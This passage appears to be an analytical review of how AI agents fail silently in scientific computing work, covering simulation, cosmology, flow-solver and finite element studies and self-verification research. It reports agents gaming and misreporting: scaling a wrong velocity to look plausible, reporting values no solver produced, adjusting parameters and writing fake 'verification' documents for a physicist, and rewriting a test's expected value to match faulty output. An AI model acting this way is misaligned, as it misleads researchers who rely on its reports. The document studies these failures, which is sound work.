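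In three more runs, the agent wrote the model in SimPy and followed the specification literally. These models agreed closely, giving times of 5.11 to 5.14 days, but those times were about 6% longer than the published model's 4.84 days. The researchers traced the gap to the published model, which was built by experts and occupied a crane in the wrong part of the building during one step. With the crane corrected, the published model gave 4.98 days, and nine new agent-built models gave 4.96 to 5.00. The new specification also changed two other handling rules, so the crane may not account for all of the closer agreement.

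Before the correction, the SimuLean models closest to the published value came from runs in which the agent had said it was only approximating some of the rules, so their agreement with the literature was partly accidental. An agent that assumes it is wrong whenever its results disagree with published work could have changed a sound model to match a faulty one.

### Fewer crashes, more silent errors

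Nearly all the failures in the factory study were silent because the agents were good enough to avoid the obvious ones. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) shows a similar shift from obvious to silent failures between weaker and stronger systems. Rawat and Flek tested CMBAgent, an open-source system of agents for cosmology, on 14 tasks that use CAMB, the established alternative to the CLASS solver. They ran each task ten times with the language model GPT-4o-mini alone, ten times with CMBAgent and ten times with CMBAgent plus CAMB's documentation. The score multiplies the accuracy of the settings by the accuracy of the computed curve, and is zero if the output file is missing or incomplete.

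| System | Trials with a complete output file | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

GPT-4o-mini alone usually failed in obvious ways. CMBAgent without documentation usually produced a complete file, but in about 47% of all trials the curve was wrong even though the settings were roughly right.

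Rawat and Flek don't state what share of the failures was silent, but their figures imply that it was between 55% and 62%. In 38% of the trials there was no complete file, in 47% the curve was wrong, and the remaining 15% were either correct or had the wrong settings.

With documentation, CMBAgent scored close to 1 on most tasks. Its mean score was 0.15 below perfect, and two tasks on which it failed silently account for about 0.135 of that gap. One required a power spectrum, which measures how strongly the cosmic microwave background varies at each angular scale. By default, CAMB multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ grows as the angular scale shrinks. At ℓ = 1,000, this factor is about 160,000. In most trials, the agent left out the option that turns the factor off, so its curves were wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other task, the agent correctly computed an efficiency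 for each angular scale but then replaced the values with their average.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The cause of the wrong results is less specific to this model, because the documentation did not specify the units or the final processing for either quantity.

Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent four research problems, with five trials each, and judged whether it reported known weaknesses in its results. It failed this test on all four. One problem was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy from how fast the galaxy rotates. The five estimates differed by a factor of up to about 800. One trial estimated 8.5 times the published mass, with a physically impossible concentration, yet its fitted curve passed close to the measured speeds. The agent reported these values without a warning.

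In the supernova problem, the agent estimated the share of dark energy in the universe and the expansion rate, H₀, from the distances of exploding stars. The dark-energy share agreed with the published value. These data can't determine H₀ on their own, because changing H₀ has the same effect as changing the assumed brightness of the stars. The agent nevertheless reported H₀ as a measurement, 69.99 ± 0.34 in one trial.

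Rawat and Flek describe H₀ as an unauthorised addition to the task, but their published prompt includes a request for it. They also attribute the result to the fit's allowed range of 50 to 90, but a result that reflected only this range would have an uncertainty of about 11.5, far more than 0.34. More probably, the distances in the data file were calculated with an assumed H₀ of about 70, and the fit returned that value, which the agent wrongly presented as a finding.

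Silent errors are hard to judge from the output alone, even for researchers. In a problem about the masses and sizes of planets, one trial gave the logarithm of a mass as 4.94. Rawat and Flek could not compare this with the literature because the scale seemed inconsistent. If the logarithm is natural, the mass is 140 times Earth's, within the uncertainty of the published value of 127 ± 17.

### OpenFOAM through a desktop

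Agents that work through a desktop fail more visibly. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests 12 models that look at screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. In each of its 14 OpenFOAM tasks, the agent has to compute a solution on a coarse and a fine grid and submit the values for every cell. The grader restarts the solver from these values to test whether they are its solution. It also checks the format, compares physical quantities with a reference range and checks for shortcuts. Of the 168 runs, 91 failed.

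| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent's typing never reached the case | 5 |
| The agent gave up before solving | 4 |
| The agent never started the solver on at least one grid | 14 |
| The solver stopped before its first iteration | 26 |
| The agent delivered a substitute for the simulation | 4 |
| A setting contradicted the task | 20 |
| The solution was unfinished | 7 |
| The agent did not export a converged solution | 5 |
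| The export lost accuracy or mixed up the data | 6 |

The first four causes cover 49 runs in which the solver ran no iterations on at least one grid. These failures are easy to see. In 18 other runs, the agent declared the task complete without noticing a wrong setting or a faulty export. Together with the four substitutes, these 18 runs make up about a quarter of all the failures.

The four strongest models failed in only eight of 56 runs, and never for any of the first four reasons. Five of the failures were wrong settings or faulty exports, and the other three were unfinished solutions. The sample is small, but it fits the pattern in the other studies that as agents get better at running the solver, a larger share of their remaining failures is silent.

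### Settings that the solver accepts

OpenFOAM reports a missing entry but may not report one it never uses. In three runs, the agent put settings in a block named SIMPLEC, which the solver does not read. In another run, the agent set a relaxation factor to zero, which kept the pressure gradient that drives the flow at zero.

Kimi K3 chose the numerical scheme linearUpwindV, a variant that the task explicitly excluded. It displayed the settings file six times in its last 24 steps, but its small terminal window showed the relevant line only twice, and it never flagged the scheme as an error. When the researchers changed that one word and reran the case, it passed. Of the 20 runs with a wrong setting, eight passed after a change to a single word or line.

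In most of these 20 runs, the agent described the right physics in its reply but then wrote something different in the file. An agent's explanation of a case is therefore weak evidence of what the solver computed.

In the four substitutions, the agent delivered values from a formula or from its own short program instead of OpenFOAM's solution. GPT-5.6 Luna did this three times and GPT-5.6 Terra once. Two of the cases concerned the flow between rotating cylinders, which has an exact formula. The task was to report what OpenFOAM computes on each grid, and the difference between the grids is evidence of the discretisation error. The formula's values may be closer to the truth than a simulation, but they don't depend on the grid, so someone who used them to judge the grids would find no error, however coarse the grids were.

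### Checks without a comparison

An agent can run a useful check and then ignore its result. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a turbulent channel flow correctly but lost accuracy when it exported the result. The task required at least eight significant digits, but the conversion program the agent used prints only six. The agent checked the number of lines, the lengths of the arrays and the header. It also computed the average velocity, which was the task's decisive check, and got 17.5451976 instead of 17.5451965. The agent did not compare this difference, which appears in the eighth digit, with the requirement. It declared the task complete with 59 of its 100 steps unused.

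An error of six parts in 100 million would not matter to most engineers. But counting lines can't detect a wrong value, however large, so the same habit can let through much bigger errors. The model could make the comparison. On a boundary-layer task, it found that the converted files had too little precision, went back to OpenFOAM's original files and passed.

In 8 of the 25 failed OpenFOAM runs that delivered results for both grids, signs of the fault appeared on the screen before the agent finished.

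In an astronomy task from the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra had to subtract the background from an X-ray count of 1,427. The background was 2.08, but the agent subtracted the background's uncertainty, 16.28, and saved 1,410.72. It later confirmed this answer by looking at the saved file.

Even an agent that recognises an impossible value may not act on it. In another *OSWorld-Science* task, the agent has to use Ansys Fluent, a commercial flow solver, to compute how the drag on a cylinder responds to changes in its shape. GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 both did not select the cylinder's wall, and Fluent returned a drag of 0 N. Kimi K3 suspected the selection, corrected it and got 1,272 N. GPT-5.6 Terra called zero "not a credible total cylinder drag" but concluded that its set-up was correct. The next calculation then had nothing to solve, so Fluent reported convergence after one iteration. GPT-5.6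 Terra reported one iteration as its result, although the correct count was 27.

### Results altered to look right

In most of the cases above, the agents reported the numbers they had computed, but some agents change the numbers. In a Fluent task about a channel with an inlet speed of 1 m/s, GPT-5.6 Luna obtained a peak velocity of 16.2 m/s, when smooth flow in such a channel should peak at about 1.5 m/s. The likely cause was an inlet speed typed as 11 instead of 1, but the agent divided the peak velocity by ten. The result, 1.62 m/s, looks plausible, although the solver had computed the wrong flow. In two other Fluent runs, Qwen-CUA reported values that no solver had produced.

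The most detailed account of altered results comes from Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, in an article that Anthropic published in March 2026. Schwartz used only written instructions to supervise Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in particle physics. The calculation was meant to predict the distribution of the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down near a kink in this distribution. The project led to a paper in two weeks instead of the year Schwartz would have expected.

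After three days, the model had written a 20-page draft with professional-looking plots. Schwartz read it closely and found that the model had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ.

The plot of the final prediction had a similar problem. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band with hard, jet and soft contributions. The model left out the hard contribution as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother. Leaving out a contribution makes a prediction look more certain than it is. For example, if the hard, jet and soft contributions were 8%, 4% and 3% and combined like independent errors, dropping the hard one would shrink the band from 9.4% to 5%.

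The model also altered the evidence for its results. When Schwartz asked it to check its formulas against a simpler approximation, it repeatedly wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper. Other agents change the tests to fit their output.

The most serious error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not spot the mistake right away. Confirming that the formula was the problem took hours. Schwartz then told Claude which part was wrong and asked it to derive that part from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculations.

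These faults call for different checks. Recomputing the uncertainty band from the original calculations would have exposed the missing contribution. Finding the error in the central formula required knowledge of the physics, because recomputing the numbers that followed from it would have shown nothing wrong. Looking at the plots would not have helped either, since the final, correct plot looks much like the altered one.

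Schwartz also attributes a motive to the model, describing it as "eager to please" and writing that it "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". The alterations are well supported for a single case, because an expert checked the work step by step and had the errors corrected. The claim that Claude hoped to go unnoticed is an interpretation. Claude did make admissions, such as "I was just masking the problem", but only after Schwartz challenged it. Schwartz also observed that, under pressure, the model tended to give whatever answer seemed to be wanted, so its admissions are weak evidence of what it was doing earlier.

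The model could have done this without intending to deceive. The visible goal was a smooth curve that agreed with the simulation, and changing a parameter was a quicker way to get one than finding the error. This could also explain why GPT-5.6 Luna divided the peak velocity by ten. To tell a shortcut from a deception, one would have to see the model's reasoning when it made each change and whether it mentioned the change in its notes.

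## Why do an agent's own checks miss its errors?

Agents usually test their work before they submit it, but this self-verification can miss errors. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted as finished, and in every case the agent had checked its program in some way.

The programs used the finite element method, which divides a structure into small elements and calculates how each one deforms. The study, from November 2026, has 17 tasks on subjects such as metal that hardens as it stretches, thin plates that bend and solid blocks that vibrate. They cover only 11 different problems, because some tasks repeat a problem with less ready-made helper code. In each task, a model gets a detailed description of the calculation and writes a Python function for it. The function passes if its outputs match those of a reference program on inputs that the model hasn't seen.

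### Writing code and writing tests

Hamdi and colleagues first had 15 models write each function five times, in a single response and without running any code. The same models separately wrote tests for the functions. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program the researchers had prepared for it. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Correct functions | Successful tests |
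|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

A model that writes good code may still be poor at checking code. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code but ranked only eighth at testing, while GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third at testing despite getting little more than half of its functions right.

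The three plate-bending tasks account for part of the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. None of Fable 5.1's tests for these tasks succeeded in 15 attempts, although it wrote correct plate code in all ten attempts that came with helper functions. Only the three OpenAI models scored above 15% on these tests. Without the plate tasks, the gap would still be large, with Fable 5.1 at about 61% and GPT-6 Astra at about 85%.

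The score doesn't distinguish between tests that accept faulty code, which let errors through, and tests that reject correct code, which lead the agent to try to repair a working program.

### One success in three attempts, or three

The study measures consistency in two ways. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 is the chance that all three do. If a model succeeds in c of its n attempts at a task, the estimates are

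Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3) and Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3),

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three attempts out of n.

If a model succeeds in three of five attempts, its Pass@3 is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any group of three must include a success. Its Pass^3 is 10%, because only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes.

A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is right. A researcher with a new problem has no reference program to compare them with, so Pass^3 better indicates how far to trust the agent.

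### What running the code changed

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they built for the study, only lets the model run Python code and submit a program. It accepts a submission only if the model has run some code and the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands, a general coding harness, also lets the model edit files, use the command line and browse the internet. Both harnesses stop the model after two million tokens, 200 steps or two hours.

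The models got 301 of 510 programs right when each was written in a single response, 355 with SimpleAgent and 322 with OpenHands. Each entry below gives Pass@3, then Pass^3, in percent.

| Model | Single response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6 / 65.9 | 96.5 / 77.1 | 91.2 / 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1 / 52.4 | 85.3 / 64.1 | 88.2 / 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6 / 38.8 | 80.6 / 38.2 | 76.5 / 37.6 |
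| Kimi K3 | 81.8 / 42.9 | 85.3 / 57.1 | 72.9 / 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2 / 42.9 | 78.2 / 41.2 | 71.2 / 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 / 14.1 | 80.0 / 53.5 | 67.6 / 27.1 |

Running the code helped DeepSeek V4 Flash most. With SimpleAgent, it solved a one-dimensional vibration task in all five attempts after failing all five without running code. Running the code made GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to solve a task at least once, but no more likely to solve it in every attempt.

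Some results got worse. Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, the number of successes rose in 41 and fell in 12 with SimpleAgent, and rose in 31 and fell in 18 with OpenHands. Each combination had only five attempts, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

Part of OpenHands' weaker result comes from runs that never finished. It hit a token or time limit in 83 of 510 runs, compared with nine for SimpleAgent. On one task about surfaces that pull apart, Kimi K3 succeeded in all five attempts when it answered in a single response, but ran out of tokens in all five runs with OpenHands. Among runs that submitted an answer, OpenHands was right in 76% and SimpleAgent in 71%, although the unfinished runs may have been on harder tasks.

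Limits don't explain every loss, since GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none on a three-dimensional vibration task even though it submitted a program every time. The comparison between harnesses is also uneven because OpenHands agents could go online. Some of them downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark.

### Six ways to miss an error

The two harnesses together produced 926 submissions, of which 249 were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues examined the wrong ones and sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks into six categories. A single submission can have weaknesses in several categories.

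| Weakness | Wrong submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tests leave out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
| The checks are too general to confirm the numbers | 175 | 70.3% |
| The test and the code share an error | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changes the test to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changes the code after the last test | 15 | 6.0% |
| The tolerance is too loose | 11 | 4.4% |

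An agent's checks can miss errors because they cover too few cases. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube aligned with the axes, where it passed, but the solver then failed the benchmark on a distorted grid. Many errors can go undetected on such a cube. The solver describes the shape of each grid element with a small matrix, the Jacobian, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero for this cube. A solver that mistakenly swapped the matrix's rows and columns would therefore still be right on the cube but wrong on a skewed element.

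Outside engineering, agents also skip the relevant check or test a stand-in, such as a helper function. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found this in 75.3% of the failed general-programming runs it examined.

**Generic checks.** On the same vibration task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that its stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the solver responded correctly when the whole body moved without deforming, and that the Jacobian was right for a unit cube, but its solver also failed on the distorted grid. The symmetry check is especially weak. A program usually builds this matrix from terms of the form BᵀDB, where B turns displacements into strains and D describes the material. If D is symmetric, the product is symmetric whatever B contains, so the check can't detect an error in B.

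Coverage and generic checks failed together in 137 of the 249 submissions, and at least one of them failed in 220.

In a task about metal that hardens, Kimi K3 used the wrong definition of a material parameter in both its program and the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the five benchmark checks. This kind of mistake is easy to make because hardening can be measured as the rise in stress per unit of plastic strain or per unit of total strain. For a metal with a stiffness of 200 GPa, a hardening value of 50 GPa measured against plastic strain equals 200 × 50 / (200 + 50) = 40 GPa measured against total strain. If an agent confuses the two in both the code and the test, the results match exactly and the test passes.

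More tests don't help if they all rest on the same assumption. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 checking programs in which agents had included a rule that the task did not justify. Agents had tested eight of these programs only on solutions that the rule allowed.

**An agent can change a test to fit its program's output.** In another hardening task, Kimi K3's test contained the correct stress, but its program gave a different value. The agent replaced the correct value in the test with a calculation that matched the program's output, much as Claude adjusted parameters to make Schwartz's plots agree. It left the program unchanged, and the program failed three of the five benchmark checks.

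**An untested late change.** After the tests had passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated the plastic strain and submitted the new version without running it. That version gave a negative accumulated plastic strain, which is impossible because this quantity can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which checks that the latest run ended cleanly but not whether the submitted code is the code that was run.

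An agent's own check can miss errors when its tolerance is too loose. In a vibration task, GPT-5.6 Luna's check allowed an error larger than the displacement it was testing, so a program that returned zero everywhere would have passed. The solver it submitted failed all six benchmark checks.

Language models assigned all these labels. Three models labeled each case separately, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they disagreed. Agreement among the first three ranged from 0.55 to 0.88, depending on the category. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

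The judges also saw how each program had failed the benchmark. That makes it easy to call the agent's tests incomplete, because any tests that a wrong program passes must have missed its error. An agent that tests only a cube can still submit a correct solver. The analysis left out successful runs, so the shares don't show whether agents that got the right answer had tested more thoroughly.

### What a passed check is worth

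To judge how far an agent's checks can be trusted, we have to count successful runs as well as failed ones. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, which covers ten models on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs per task. They used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution and to record what its next checks showed. They then replayed the run to that point and graded the solution with the official tests.

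Agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions, and agents repaired about half of the errors they caught.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Correct after a passed check | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
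| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors, probably because they made fewer obvious ones. Solutions that passed their checks were still more likely to be correct, because more of their solutions were correct before checking. Of 100 first solutions by GPT-5.5, about 49 are correct and 51 are wrong. Its checks pass about 45 of the correct ones and 26 of the wrong ones, so a little under two thirds of the solutions that pass are correct. Qwen3.5-9B catches a larger share of its errors, but it makes so many that most of the solutions that pass are wrong.

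Self-verification is still worth having, since accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first solution and the last. The 61% figure also slightly overstates the problem, because it counts only the first round of checks and an agent may find the error later.

However, errors that survive the first checks can last a long time. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents extended their own programs in stages without being told whether earlier stages had passed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents got the new behaviour right in 22.6% of stages after a failure, compared with 70.2% after a success.

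### Self-correction before agents

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers without outside information. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

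Earlier studies that found gains from revision used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4 improved to 97.5% with that help, but someone who already has the correct answers has little need for the model.

Programs are easier to correct because a computer can run them. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), models that examined and revised their own code improved by up to 12% on problems with unit tests, but by only 2–3% on database queries that had no unit tests.

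A repair also has to be better than a fresh attempt. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repaired programs with the same number of new ones. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, its success rate was 5% higher than with new programs alone. When it wrote two and tried ten repairs on each, the rate was 3% lower. Better diagnoses helped much more. When human programmers explained the errors instead of GPT-4, the share of repairs that worked rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

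These models are long out of date, and newer ones are better at correcting their own errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them without help (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). Training can improve this skill further, according to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026).

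Outside information still makes a large difference. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models that reviewed a finished program did barely better than chance. Naming the failing tests once helped a coding agent about as much as telling it three times that verification had failed. The agent kept its false belief about its program when it was told only that verification had failed, but the name of a failing test gave it a fact that contradicted the belief.

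### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried giving the final checks to a second agent. A coder writes the function and may run its code up to three times before handing over a version. A tester has the same task description but can't see the coder's source code or conversation. It writes tests, runs them on a compiled version, and sends back written feedback with the names of the tests that failed. The tester keeps its tests from one version to the next, and only it can submit the program.

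With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles swapped, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%. All 170 runs ended with a submission, and 16 submissions were wrong.

One run with Fable 5.1 as coder and Astra as tester shows how the tester can help. The task was to model hyperelasticity, the behavior of materials such as rubber that stretch a long way and spring back. Fable 5.1's first version matched an exact solution for uniform stretching within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, and an agent working alone could easily have stopped there. Astra tried other loads and grids, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After Fable 5.1 corrected the tangent, the derivative the solver uses to improve its guess, four tests still failed.

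Astra then shifted the whole boundary by the same amount. The inside of the body should have moved with it, but the interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable 5.1 traced the error to a wrong derivative in the functions that interpolate the displacement within each element. The third version passed the benchmark and all 27 tests that Astra had written by then.

Shifting the whole body is the kind of generic check that misled GLM-5.2. A correct solver always passes such a check, so a failure reveals an error, but many wrong solvers also pass.

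### Separation, a second model or more computing?

The scores don't show that separating the two roles caused the improvement. Hamdi and colleagues compared the pair with single responses from the same two models (Pass^3 of 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable 5.1). But the pair also combined two strong models, used more computing and could run code. They didn't run either model alone in SimpleAgent, so we don't know how much of the gain it would have achieved without a partner. They also designed the arrangement after studying failures on the same 17 tasks, so it might help less on new ones.

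A fair test would give the same token limit to Astra alone, to Fable 5.1 alone, and to two copies of one model as coder and tester. Hamdi and colleagues also call for a comparison with equal compute. This matters because debate between copies of a model can do worse than a majority vote that uses the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% on school mathematics with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

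Some evidence suggests that a verifier benefits more from a fresh context than from a different model. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three software services and compared the builder's own tests with those of a separate verifier. A verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation caught more faults. A verifier from another provider caught no more than one based on the same model. However, the builder's original programs were correct, so the experiment measured how thorough the tests were and could not show whether a different model is better at spotting a misunderstanding.

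Two models can also share a misunderstanding. Sion and April point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail together. The finite element study may contain an example. All six wrong submissions by the Astra coder and Fable 5.1 tester came from two tasks that require the same difficult interpolation formulas for a triangular plate element. Fable 5.1 approved a wrong version of these formulas in four of five runs, even though its tests for the same formulas had caught every planted fault in the earlier trial. Tests that catch planted faults may therefore miss the errors models actually make.

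### Contrary evidence that agents leave unused

A good test helps only if the agent acts on the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents use evidence in eight areas, including molecular simulation, circuits and the identification of unknown molecules. It covers more than 25,000 runs of three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two simple harnesses.

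Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of the runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and linked related steps. The researchers counted a test result as unused evidence if it had no link to any later judgement or hypothesis. The agent left some evidence unused in 68% of the runs and never changed a belief in 71%. In 26%, it revised a hypothesis because evidence had refuted it, and in only 7% did it use several independent tests to check one hypothesis.

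In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which the size of a signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One signal corresponded to six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but three in the measurement. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then attributed the mismatch to simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

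The 68% is easy to misread. It is the share of runs with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored. A model that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some unused, which may be why the most capable of the three did worst on this measure:

| Share of runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
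| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 26% figure also needs careful interpretation, because many runs may never have produced evidence against the agent's hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made revisions more often than it left contradictions unresolved.

The labelling may also make agents look worse than they were. Its instructions excluded uncertain links, and a missing link makes evidence look unused. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels in a sample of 25 runs, but checking existing labels is a weaker test for missing links.

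In one published example, GPT-4o was running LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, and mistook a directory for the file that describes the forces between them. After several errors, it pointed its script to a file inside that directory, and the run stopped because all eight atoms had been lost. GPT-4o blamed rapid heating or too little time to settle. Ríos-García and colleagues count six hypotheses in this run and no revisions, although the agent had corrected the path without stating that its earlier belief was wrong.

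An agent can reach a correct answer through reasoning that its own data contradict. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes agents that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 8 of 28 attempts, the result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when the conditions changed.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that changing the harness can't repair these habits. In their statistical analysis, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the choice of harness for 1.5%. But their two harnesses differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls, and neither included a separate tester or a rule about when to submit. In the finite element study, where the harnesses differed more, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.7% of its programs right with OpenHands and 65.9% with SimpleAgent.

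## Which safeguards catch errors, and what must people still check?

Agents miss many of their own errors, so a research group needs checks that don't depend on the agent's judgement. One option is a separate tester, which did well in the finite element study. Most of the other checks are older than language models. Each check tests for one level of success and can miss errors at the levels below it in this table.

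| Level | Safeguards | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Exit code, end of the log, a search for NaN values | The iteration may not have settled |
| Converged | Residuals, a steady final value, conservation laws | The grid may be too coarse |
| Accurate | Grid study, manufactured solution, error bounds, reference code | The equations or inputs may not fit the question |
| Right problem | Comparison with the request, version records, measurements, expert review | The reviewer may share the agent's misunderstanding |

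### Finished runs and physical laws

An exit code is weak evidence that a run worked. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, had language models write programs that compute the electric field around an electrode in heart tissue. One program returned exit code 0, which signals success, but its output contained NaN values. A warning doesn't always mean that a run has failed, either. The solver behind *AutoMOOSE* sometimes prints a divergence warning, shortens its time step and continues normally, so the harness checks the log for the line that confirms completion.

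AutoMOOSE then passes each finished run to a separate agent, the Skeptic, which looks for violations of physical laws. Most of its tests concern grain growth in copper. A metal consists of small crystals called grains, and in hot metal the large grains grow at the expense of the small ones. If a two-dimensional sample starts with N₀ grains and has N left after time t, theory predicts

1/N − 1/N₀ = k t,

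where the rate k rises with temperature.

| The run must | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|
| Reach the requested end time | The solver diverged, often because the time step was too long |
| Start with the requested number of grains | A fault in the program that creates the initial state |
| Never show a sustained rise in the number of grains | False new grains, or a fault in the program that counts them |
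| Show 1/N rising in a straight line, with R² of at least 0.90 (1 is a perfect line) | The simulated time was too short |

For an iron-chromium alloy that separates into two phases, the Skeptic has stricter tests. The total amount of chromium may change by at most one part in 100,000, and the free energy must fall. If the chromium total changes by more than that, the likely cause is an unconverged solution or a method that doesn't conserve mass.

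A separate recovery module uses the Skeptic's diagnosis to change the input, for example by halving the first time step, and the new run has to pass every test again. The module gets three attempts. AutoMOOSE's developers checked that it classifies real logs correctly, but they left a full test on real failures to future work.

AutoMOOSE wrote valid input for all 25 grain-growth tasks. Of the 25 runs, 19 finished and 15 passed the Skeptic. The same 15 met the benchmark's own criteria, but this agreement is weak evidence that the Skeptic works, because the benchmark and the Skeptic both require a finished run and an R² of at least 0.90.

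Six of the ten failed runs never finished, which the log alone would have shown. The Skeptic was needed only to flag the other four, which finished but narrowly missed the limit on R². Those four may have been correct simulations, because the law describes the average behaviour of many grains, and in a sample of 15, every grain that disappears causes a visible jump. In a separate comparison, input files written by people gave R² values of 0.750 at 450 K and 0.804 at 600 K, so the Skeptic would have rejected those runs too.

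Wrong runs can also obey the law. A fault in AutoMOOSE gave four runs placeholder material constants, which made the grain boundaries far too mobile. The published results list three of the four as obeying the law, and those three failed only because they did not finish. This evidence is uncertain because the paper also describes the runs as diverging at the first step.

Trying to recover a number that the user put in is a more revealing check. The rate k depends on temperature through an activation energy, which the user had set to 0.230 eV. Runs with 15 grains gave 0.296 eV, 29% too high, although the points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.994). A campaign of 1,000 runs with up to 500 grains gave 0.228 eV after a correction for sample size.

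Checking an exact conservation law won't catch every wrong input, because a simulation can satisfy the law with the wrong values. The eight behavioural checks on the factory models missed the doubled demand for the same reason.

### Manufactured solutions

A grid study can show that the answer approaches a limit, but not that the limit is correct. The method of manufactured solutions lets people check the limit against a known answer, which they choose first.

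Take a rod of length 1 with a steady heat source f, a conductivity of 1 and both ends at temperature zero. The temperature u satisfies −u″ = f. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a solution, here u = sin(πx).
2. Put it into the equation to find the source that produces it. The second derivative of sin(πx) is −π² sin(πx), so f = π² sin(πx).
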